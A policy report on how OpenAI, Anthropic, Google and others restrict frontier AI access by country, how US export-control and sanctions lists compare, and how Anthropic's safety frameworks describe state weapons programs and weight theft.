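# Country restrictions on frontier AI access and the question of which states' weapons programs count

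## Background: access lists, safety frameworks and state weapons programs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them do not offer them everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, each publish a supported-country list and refuse users outside the listed countries. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither list. The US government also keeps country lists. Most of these predate the current generation of AI models and serve purposes such as arms embargoes or military purchasing, but officials have begun to apply country and nationality rules to AI models.

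The same developers publish safety frameworks, policies that specify the safeguards required for each dangerous capability of a model. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. Many thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help governments' weapons programs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines it as the ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Neither this threshold nor the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) name a country. The 2026 thresholds use the phrase "well-resourced team"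 in place of "moderately resourced state programs".

Anthropic's policy about weapons does not name the governments Anthropic meant by "state programs", but in September 2025, while that wording was in force, the company named China in a sales restriction. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), an announcement about Anthropic's terms of service, counted China among "adversarial nations" and barred businesses controlled by owners from unsupported regions, wherever those businesses operate. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its models might end up serving hostile militaries. The announcement does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and its stated reasons differ somewhat from those of the weapons policy.

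### Three questions

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whom developers refuse to serve, whose weapons programs governments and developers fear, and whose uplift a capability threshold measures.

Refusal of service depends on location and, at Anthropic since September 2025, on ownership. It applies to everyone in a restricted place, so a schoolteacher in Tehran is shut out along with a weapons laboratory there. Fear of a weapons program depends on a judgment about what a government is trying to build and against whom it might use it. Uplift depends on what an actor can already do. A model may greatly help a program with a few competent chemists but add little to one that has run for decades, which is presumably why Anthropic included "moderately resourced" in its threshold. That phrase would fit a program of the same size whether its government was friendly or hostile to the United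 States.

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* included Iraq in April 2026, and OpenAI listed it in June 2026 among the countries where customers may use its models. Yet Iraq faces strict US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, sorts countries into groups for licensing in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Iraq has a mark in all five columns of that table's Country Group D: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile technology, and US arms embargo. A mark is a reason for stricter licensing, not a finding that Iraq has a weapons program today. Anthropic's 2025 uplift threshold would have covered an Iraqi program if, and only if, it had moderate resources and expert teams. Libya has the same five marks, but OpenAI serves it and Anthropic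 does not.

### Routes to a model

People reach a frontier model in four ways, and a country restriction works differently on each.

Most individuals use frontier models through an app. To use Anthropic's chatbot, they must be physically in a supported location and, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, log in with a phone number from one. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts for "accessing or offering access" to its services outside the listed countries, so a customer may not build a product on the API and offer it to users in, say, Russia. Customers can also go through cloud resellers such as Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. Anthropic describes their availability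 there by Amazon cloud region. The customer's account is with Amazon, so Anthropic has to rely to some degree on Amazon's knowledge of who the customer is.

On all of these routes the model stays on computers run by the developer or its partner. Because every request passes through those computers, the operator can check a user's location, phone number or corporate ownership, and can close the account. These checks can fail. Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that companies from restricted regions kept gaining access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It therefore added a rule refusing any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

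Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A license can forbid use in a given country, but the developer cannot refuse requests once the weights have been downloaded. The same is true of stolen weights, which is why safety frameworks cover security as well as use. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy described the third level of its security standards as protection against weight theft by non-state adversaries and the fourth as protection against "state-level adversaries", again without naming any states. At the time, Anthropic's models had to meet only the second level.

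Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, makes this distinction somewhat less clear. A company that has an account for a few months can copy some of a model's abilities and keep them after a later ban.

### Export control and the cloud

For a long time, U.S. export law hardly addressed who may use an American model, because its rules apply to transfers of items and technology. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, a company may need a license to send an item abroad, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

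In 2008 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet counted as an export. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer controlled software to install would be an export, but the computing itself was a service outside the EAR, and the provider had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to finished software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. Some of the users in question were foreign governments, and BIS saw no basis for requiring a license for them either, though it acknowledged that technology, as distinct from software, might cross the border in such an arrangement.

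Neither opinion concerns a language model, but both closely fit chatbots, whose users send text to a server and get text back without ever receiving the model. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that BIS tied these opinions to particular facts and never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud.

The 2009 letter contains one exception for weapons work. Even where a service falls outside the EAR, BIS wrote, an American provider needs a license if it knows that the service will directly assist certain weapons work, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. For missiles, the rule as BIS then quoted it applied to work in or by the countries of Group D:4. For chemical and biological weapons, which AI developers worry about most, it applied to every country, so a provider needed a license to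 knowingly help even an ally's program.

The Treasury administers sanctions, a separate body of law that includes comprehensive embargoes on Cuba and Iran. A developer that turns away users in Iran may therefore be legally required to do so. BIS's cloud opinions contain no comparable duty to turn away an ordinary user in China.

According to IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China but do not clearly cover the same chips when a customer rents them through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In March it was waiting in a Senate committee.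 Its sponsors aim mainly at rented chips, but Latham & Watkins note that the Senate text also mentions training AI models that can help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction.

The executive branch has both withdrawn and imposed restrictions. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of some closed models' weights, but BIS began rescinding it that May, two days before it was due to take effect (Baker McKenzie 2025). In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models. Neither had been under export control before, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The order was probably an is-informed letter, a non-public notice to a single company that it needs a license for a given export.

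### The US government's lists of adversaries

The U.S. government has several lists that could supply the missing names, rather than one. The table below shows four that come up often in discussions of AI access. The countries on each list are taken from BIS and eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, both as they stood in August 2026, and from U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which covers the armed forces. Baker McKenzie confirms that China is in Group D:5.

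| List | Purpose | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Country Group D:5 (EAR) | Export licensing for countries under a US arms embargo | Belarus, China, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, among others |
| Country Group E (EAR) | Export licensing for countries that the US classes as supporters of terrorism or embargoes on its own | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| "Foreign adversary" (15 CFR 791.4) | Control of transactions in information and communications technology | China with Hong Kong and Macau, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and the "Maduro Regime" |
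| "Covered nation" (10 USC 4872) | Limits on Pentagon purchases of certain magnets, tungsten and tantalum | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia |

Iran and North Korea are the only countries on all of the last three lists. China and Russia, which dominate most discussion of AI and national security, are not in Group E, whose criteria are terrorism and embargo. Cuba is a foreign adversary but not a covered nation, and Syria is neither. Belarus, Iraq and Libya appear only in Group D:5. The foreign-adversary list names the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro rather than Venezuela itself. It also counts Macau as part of China, while BIS gives Macau a separate row.

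These lists differ partly because each has its own test for membership. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its version overrides BIS's table if the two differ. The Secretary of Commerce names foreign adversaries for conduct "significantly adverse to the national security of the United States", and the regulation limits the label to one executive order and the rules made under it. Congress wrote the covered-nation definition to keep certain suppliers out of military hardware, and reused the same four countries for printed circuit boards and drones.

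None of the four uses a weapons program as its test. The closest equivalent in US export law is the set of columns beside D:5, which mark countries of nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile concern. Those columns include some countries that AI developers serve, such as Israel and Pakistan. BIS has nonetheless used D:5 as a rough stand-in for weapons concerns. Baker McKenzie reports that in May 2025 BIS warned American companies that they may need a license to support the training of AI models for firms headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, if they know that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

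### The de facto list claim

One proposed answer to the puzzle, which this report calls the de facto list claim, is that access restrictions, not safety frameworks, determine which states' programs count as adversary programs. The argument is that a threshold about "state programs" has no practical effect until someone decides which states to keep away from the model, and developers make that decision in their lists of supported countries, together with any ownership rule. On this view, the list of supported countries also serves as a list of adversary programs.

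The main ground for doubt is that a developer may leave a country off its list for reasons unrelated to weapons. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and only the security risks need involve a hostile government. A framework's safeguards also apply in supported countries. Anthropic's filters against work on chemical and biological weapons apply to users in both Baghdad and Paris, with exemptions for customers it trusts.

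Sanctions law alone would produce some overlap between the lists and the usual adversaries, so overlap will not settle the matter. The claim needs evidence that the lists affect how developers or officials judge weapons risk, either by leading them to treat a program as a threat because its country is refused access, or by leading them to disregard a program in a country that is served. The lists may instead govern only who gets an account, and the frameworks only how dangerous a model is, in which case no document specifies which states' programs count.

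## Company lists of supported countries and OpenAI's July 2024 block

### How a list works

A developer that publishes only a list of supported countries can refuse a country without naming it or giving a reason. OpenAI publishes no separate list of unsupported places and tells customers that its API is unavailable anywhere missing from the supported list. Someone who tries to open an account from such a place gets an error message. OpenAI's help article about that message, *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, offers no explanation beyond another copy of the list.

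This makes omissions hard to interpret. Greenland is missing from OpenAI's API list, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes it, along with Aruba, Bermuda and other overseas territories. The omission presumably has nothing to do with security. The API list may count Greenland as part of Denmark, or OpenAI may have overlooked it. Kosovo, a close American partner, is on neither OpenAI's lists nor Anthropic's. Anthropic also lists "Herzegovina" between Haiti and Honduras, in addition to Bosnia and Herzegovina, which suggests that nobody reviewed each entry on national security grounds.

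Other companies' products often have the same limits. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, hides a model from users in regions where the model's developer restricts it. According to Cursor's *Regions and model availability*, the developer may reject these users' requests even if they supply their own API key.

### What the checks can establish

To apply its list, a developer has to work out where a user is, and it has only indirect evidence.

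The internet address a request comes from usually indicates a country, but the person using the model may be elsewhere, and the address does not reveal their nationality or employer. Business traffic is especially hard to locate because requests come from a company's servers, not its customers' devices. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who got a warning from OpenAI about traffic from unsupported regions and could not tell which of several projects had caused it. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support staff attributed the traffic to China or Hong Kong. The source was apparently an app that ran on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and accounted for about 5 percent of the developer's traffic.

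A phone number shows which country's operator issued it. A Russian who moves to Berlin and keeps a Russian number fails Anthropic's phone check despite living in a country that Anthropic serves.

Payment details are somewhat better evidence of residence, because banks normally check their customers' identities. Anthropic tells customers whose cards are declined to check their billing address against its list of supported billing locations. But users of a free service don't have to provide payment details.

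A developer can also ask business customers for registration documents. These show where a company was incorporated but not necessarily who owns it, which Anthropic must also check to apply its 2025 ownership rule. Of these checks, only business identity is likely to reveal that a customer is, for example, a military research institute. A developer can learn almost nothing about what someone wants a model for from their location, phone number and credit card.

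### OpenAI's July 2024 enforcement

Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that ChatGPT has been officially unavailable in China since its launch in November 2022. For the next year and a half, OpenAI applied its list of supported countries loosely, and many Chinese developers used its models. In *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*, an industry insider told the South China Morning Post's Chen that some start-ups built whole products on the API and paid OpenAI for access.

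In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers that it would begin blocking API traffic from unsupported places on July 9. Screenshots of the emails spread on Chinese social media. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had not named the countries affected, and inferred from OpenAI's list of supported countries that the main ones would be China (with Hong Kong), Russia, North Korea and Iran.

OpenAI's July 2024 block left its list of supported countries unchanged. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) described the block as enforcement of an existing policy, since OpenAI's guidelines already allowed it to suspend accounts used from unlisted countries. From July 9, the company screened users' locations more strictly. Reports of the effect differ. Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, expected developers to be affected most, while Asia Times reported that ordinary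 users in mainland China and Hong Kong could no longer connect to the chatbot either. Caixin Global found some Chinese developers who noticed no immediate difference.

OpenAI said very little about its reasons. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic from regions where we do not support access", without saying why. Bloomberg called the motive unclear, but pointed out that OpenAI had announced in May that it had cut off at least five covert influence operations, and that Washington was pressing to limit Chinese access to advanced AI. The Decoder treated the block as part of an effort against misuse, and noted that in February OpenAI and Microsoft had identified five state-backed hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among their users.

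Concern about misuse is a plausible motive, but it does not fully explain OpenAI's list of supported countries. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had uncovered influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, yet Israel is on the list. Chinese observers tended to see an economic motive. Asia Times quoted a Guangdong writer who thought the United States feared that generative AI would make Chinese industry more productive. None of these accounts mentions nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

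Within a day, Chinese AI companies were trying to win over the blocked developers. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, announced a "special migration plan" with training courses and 150 million free tokens, the units of text used to measure model usage. It also promised heavy users membership benefits and technical help, according to Caixin Global. Alibaba offered a similar transition to its Qwen-plus model, at a much lower price than OpenAI's. Chen's insider expected Chinese developers to turn to local models if OpenAI held to its rules, so the block gave OpenAI's Chinese competitors customers they might otherwise have struggled to attract.

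### China's own restrictions and the Microsoft exception

OpenAI's policy is only part of the reason ChatGPT is missing from China. The Chinese government also restricts foreign internet services and has its own rules for generative AI, so even if OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, it would probably still need Beijing's permission to offer ChatGPT to the public there. In November 2023, a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service asked on the company's support forum whether Microsoft would undergo the security assessment in China's "deep synthesis" rules, which govern AI-generated content, and whether developers should wait for official approval before releasing apps in China (Spark Developer, 2023, *Azure OpenAI compliance with Chinese laws*). The post doesn't show how regulators apply those rules, but it shows that at least one developer saw Chinese law as an obstacle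 months before OpenAI tightened its block.

Google's absence from China dates to 2010. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), which draws on Reuters interviews, recounts that Google left because of censorship and cyberattacks, while Microsoft accepted the censorship requirements and stayed.

Microsoft, which has its own rights to sell OpenAI's models through Azure, also stayed when OpenAI enforced its ban in 2024. In June its Hong Kong office told the South China Morning Post that nothing had changed for eligible customers there, and that OpenAI, as an independent company, "makes its own decisions". The newspaper's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong* explains that the models ran on computers outside the territory. Microsoft gave the same answer about mainland China in July, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*.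 For a few months, anyone in mainland China with an Azure subscription, including individual programmers, could lawfully use models that OpenAI itself refused to provide.

Microsoft ended this access for individuals on October 21, 2024. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* reported that the company closed individual subscriptions in mainland China, citing local regulatory requirements, but kept its business customers. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* called Azure the only compliant channel to OpenAI's models left after July. Individual developers therefore lost access twice in four months, first because of OpenAI's policy and then, if Microsoft's explanation is right, because of Chinese rules.

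Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses. Constantin (2026), in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*, cites Bloomberg's finding that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly for OpenAI models. Microsoft does not sell Anthropic's models in China. According to *微软当起倒爷* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news item, Microsoft says it sells AI models there only to established companies, uses automated monitoring to detect abuse and complies fully with the rules.

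In November The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported talks on a further expansion. According to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms were distilling its models, but The Information did not accuse ByteDance of doing so. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) reports that members of Congress then asked Microsoft for a briefing.

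### The lists compared

The table compares Anthropic's list from April 2026 with OpenAI's and Google's API lists from mid-2026. It covers every UN member missing from at least one list, plus Hong Kong and Macau.

| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria | No | No | No |
| Hong Kong, Macau | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
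| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |

All three companies exclude the same seven states. Beyond those, OpenAI excludes one UN member, Google two and Anthropic fourteen. OpenAI serves Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the Russian-occupied regions under US sanctions, while Anthropic and Google list the country without qualification. Google advises people in unlisted places to try Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. It gives this advice for both Myanmar and North Korea, although US sanctions surely rule out serving North Korea through any product.

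Microsoft and SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI, define their exclusions by category. Microsoft (2026) offers its Copilot assistant in more than 170 markets, but not in mainland China or "embargoed markets". Unlike the three developers in the table, Microsoft serves Hong Kong.

SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) requires users of its Grok chatbot to declare that they are not located in, residents of or nationals of any country under US "trade or economic sanctions or embargoes", or any region that the US government has designated as supporting terrorism. This export-control clause names no countries, but Cuba, Iran and North Korea clearly qualify. China's status is less clear, because the United States has an arms embargo on it and sanctions on particular Chinese companies and officials, but no general trade embargo.

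The lists have mostly grown. Anthropic's chatbot reached 95 countries in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*, and Anthropic now serves more than 170. Google has added Albania and Andorra, which it did not list in 2024. OpenAI's coverage was already close to complete in June 2024, when the South China Morning Post put it at more than 188 countries and regions. Its API list had 188 entries two years later. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were missing from OpenAI's list in 2024 and are still missing.

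### Why a company might leave a country out

Sanctions law is the simplest explanation for the exclusion of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the four countries in Group E of the US export regulations. It explains the exclusion of Russia and Belarus less fully, because US sanctions on them are broad but not total. US law evidently does not require OpenAI to exclude China, because Microsoft is subject to the same law and openly sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies.

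Local regulation can keep a product out of friendly countries too. Windows Latest (2023) reported that Microsoft left Europe out of the September 2023 launch of Copilot in Windows because of privacy laws there. That autumn, Canada was not among the 95 countries Anthropic supported, and Google's Bard was not available there either, though ChatGPT was. These gaps closed as the companies expanded.

Commercial considerations probably matter more than the companies admit. Each additional country brings legal and support costs, and a small or unstable market may not repay them. Anthropic leaves out fourteen countries that at least one of the other two companies supports, and many of these have seen recent wars or US sanctions against particular officials and armed groups. A cautious compliance department might decide that the revenue from South Sudan is not worth the work of screening customers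 there. This is a guess, as Anthropic has not explained these omissions individually. The commercial motive is different in China, where the market is large but the customers include rivals. Constantin reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic cite fears of intellectual-property theft as well as harmful use, and OpenAI's complaints to Microsoft in 2026 were about copying.

Security is the reason for excluding countries that best fits the claim that these are de facto lists, and only Anthropic has argued it at length. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic made that case about China and authoritarian governments generally, but did not specify which risk keeps each place off the list. No comparable argument exists for Ethiopia or Nicaragua.

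Google supports Venezuela but not Myanmar, while OpenAI does the reverse. These differences seem more likely to come from the companies' lawyers reaching different conclusions about the same legal and commercial risks in a few marginal countries than from disagreement about which states are adversaries. The seven states that all three companies refuse are more likely to reflect a shared judgment about adversaries, though sanctions alone would have excluded four of them.

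### Ordinary users in excluded countries

About 1.7 billion people, a fifth of humanity, live in those seven states, and very few of them have any connection to a weapons program. A student in Havana or a translator in Minsk loses a useful tool because of the conduct of a government they did not freely choose and cannot easily remove. The loss grows as people elsewhere come to rely on frontier models for study and work. The restriction also seems badly aimed, since a state laboratory is far better able than a student to obtain a model some other way.

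SpaceXSI's terms go furthest in this direction because they cover nationality as well as location. Read literally, they bar a Cuban nurse who has lived in Madrid for ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic would serve that nurse if the phone and payment details were in order.

Companies can partly answer this complaint. Where an embargo forbids the service, a developer has no choice, and the complaint is with the US government. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion in China applies regardless of what people at a company want, so a customer's good intentions would be no protection. The argument is serious for businesses, which hold data and build products that a government may want, but much weaker for someone who uses a chatbot to practice English.

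A developer could also reply that its checks establish too little to reliably tell the student from the weapons chemist. But the same is true in Pakistan and Iraq, where it accepts the risk and relies on filters and account monitoring to catch dangerous requests. As a compromise, a developer might open its consumer app, wherever sanctions allow it, to individuals in countries such as China and Russia and keep the ban on companies. Microsoft does nearly the reverse in mainland China, where individuals can get neither Copilot nor a subscription to OpenAI's models, while ByteDance buys those models on a very large scale.

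## How safety frameworks describe state actors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The latest on Anthropic's list is version 3.4, from July 2026. Governments appear in them as possible builders of weapons, as thieves of model weights and as reckless developers of AI. None of the weapons thresholds or security standards names a country, but their wording guides what Anthropic tests for and which attackers it tries to keep away from its weights.

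### States as builders of weapons

When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it mentioned both governments and terrorists as actors who might misuse a model to create bioweapons. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic expected models to raise the risk from non-state attackers first, and it wrote the misuse part of the third level, ASL-3, with those attackers in mind. In a footnote, it excluded governments and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and promised to consider them at higher levels, which it had not yet defined.

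Anthropic gave no reason for this order, but it may follow from how the company measured risk, which was to compare a model's help with what people could already get from search engines and textbooks. By that measure, a knowledgeable chatbot helps a hobbyist much more than it helps a government laboratory with its own virologists, so a model should become dangerous in a hobbyist's hands first. Anthropic's early guess about level four described the scale of the danger but did not specify who would cause it. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, or if releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

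Anthropic introduced capability thresholds in October 2024 and added one for governments in March 2025. By May 2025 it had two weapons thresholds. The lower one, CBRN-3, concerned significant help to people with an undergraduate-level technical background. An appendix specified that these people would have funding, up to a year and full access to the model, and that Anthropic would compare their results with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The upper threshold, CBRN-4, concerned "moderately resourced state programs" and had no time limit, budget or baseline year.

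The appendix did give CBRN-4 a working definition. A model would cross the threshold if it allowed a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". This is an odd reading of the threshold, which concerns help to government programs. The definition uses a government program only as the standard for a team of junior biologists, who could work for a sect or a company as easily as for a ministry of defense. A program with "relevant expert teams" presumably employs better people than that. A model could speed up such a program considerably without bringing entry-level biologists close to world-class level.

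The definition also covered only biology, although the threshold included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would not have helped anyone judge whether a model could assist a government in enriching uranium.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published in February 2026, dropped the word "state" from the threshold. Under this version, a model meets the threshold if it can significantly help threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer had their own threshold.

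Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in May, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern", and kept the change in version 3.4. A model now meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to take a new weapon from design to release in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote describes the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. The revision made the threshold easier to reach because a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now suffices, but harder because the model must functionally substitute for an expert, not just "significantly help".

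Millions of dollars is a small sum for a government. The footnote could equally describe a poor country's secret laboratory or a private group with one rich backer. Anthropic says it means the sorts of teams that real-world threat actors could realistically assemble, but it does not identify those actors.

Anthropic came closest to identifying them in its first Risk Report, from February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced these reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its current models every few months. Anthropic wrote that it was focusing on new chemical and biological weapons from "moderately well-resourced programs". It added that international agreements prohibit such programs and that there is credible evidence of secret ones, citing nine pages of the US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties, which assesses governments by name.

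The footnote counts against the claim that Anthropic's list of supported countries is a de facto list of the states whose weapons programs count. As evidence that secret weapons programs exist, Anthropic relied on the State Department's findings of treaty violations rather than on its own list. The footnote supports only the statement that such programs exist, and does not make those findings Anthropic policy. The wording of the thresholds would stay the same if the State Department changed any of its findings.

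The table shows how the wording of the highest weapons threshold and of the security standards changed.

| Version | Who receives the help | Country named | State-backed theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Non-state attackers; governments left to later levels | None | Theft should cost a state significant expense |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | "Moderately resourced state programs" | None | ASL-3 excludes states that target Anthropic specifically; a planned ASL-4 would stop them |
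| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None | Strong protection recommended to the whole industry, without a unilateral promise |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | None | As in 3.0 |

### States as thieves of model weights

Many of the policy's references to states concern the theft of model weights. Anthropic could not apply its filters or country list to a stolen model.

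In 2023 Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model and that states could not do so "without significant expense". The 2025 policy was more specific and promised less about states. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic committed to protecting the weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets with standard techniques. The standard excluded state-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically, for example with novel attacks or by recruiting an employee.

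Anthropic justified this exclusion with the uplift threshold. Before relying on ASL-3 protection, it had to confirm through further testing that a model was not close to the next threshold, which for weapons concerned state programs. If a model would add little to what a government can already do, stealing it would not make that government much more dangerous. The two kinds of reference to states are therefore connected, because security against theft by states could wait as long as the model was of little use to their weapons programs.

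The argument is sound for weapons, but it makes the security standard depend on an uplift test that is very hard to run. It also doesn't cover the case where a government steals a model and passes it on. Anthropic considered this in its February 2026 Risk Report and thought it unlikely, because the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down.

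In version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The earlier requirement had excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft.

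In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models, but it made an exception for sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing. It had also removed some dangerous material from the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, but conceded that a sophisticated actor who held the weights could plausibly undo the removal with further training.

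Since version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic has recommended that the whole industry adopt stronger security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that cross the upper weapons threshold. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND and aims to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, the company had long accepted that a single developer might not be able to defend against state-level cyber threats.

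The recommendations also contain the closest thing in the policy to a rule about which actors count as threats. Anthropic would calibrate security for the most advanced models to the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Actors inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. An actor would pass this test by accepting enforceable safety rules, regardless of any alliance with the United States, so a Chinese developer could pass and an American one could fail. A supported-country list, by contrast, excludes countries regardless of how their developers behave.

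Anthropic's policy also covers AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons development. It recommends that developers of these systems show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons research could presumably fall under this threshold, but Anthropic currently evaluates only the automation of AI research.

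### States as rival developers

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained an emergency clause about a "rogue state". Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its own restrictions, after consulting governments, if such a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defense. The 2025 version had a broader clause: if any other developer passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements and would press the US government to regulate.

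Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a named role to only one government, that of the United States. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than the basic safeguards, but made no similar promise to any other country where it has customers.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discusses whether the company's work speeds up AI development elsewhere and whether that is harmful. It lists preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes as one possible benefit of acceleration. Anthropic used the same political division in September 2025 to justify its ban on companies controlled from unsupported regions. In the Risk Report, the division appears in a discussion of competition but not in the preceding assessment of new chemical and biological weapons, which describes threat actors only by their resources and expertise.

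### Other frameworks and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described actors by skill or resources in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningfully helping novices create known threats. One criterion for its "Critical" threshold was enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. That expert could be a government scientist or anyone else with the training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 concerned significant help to a "low-resourced actor" who could then cause mass casualties.

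*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, says such company frameworks provided a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks' neutral wording carried over into the laws. SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One listed route is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition names no foreign country, but it exempts lawful activity of the US federal government.

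The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also refers to "malicious actors" without naming states. It leaves developers to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop.

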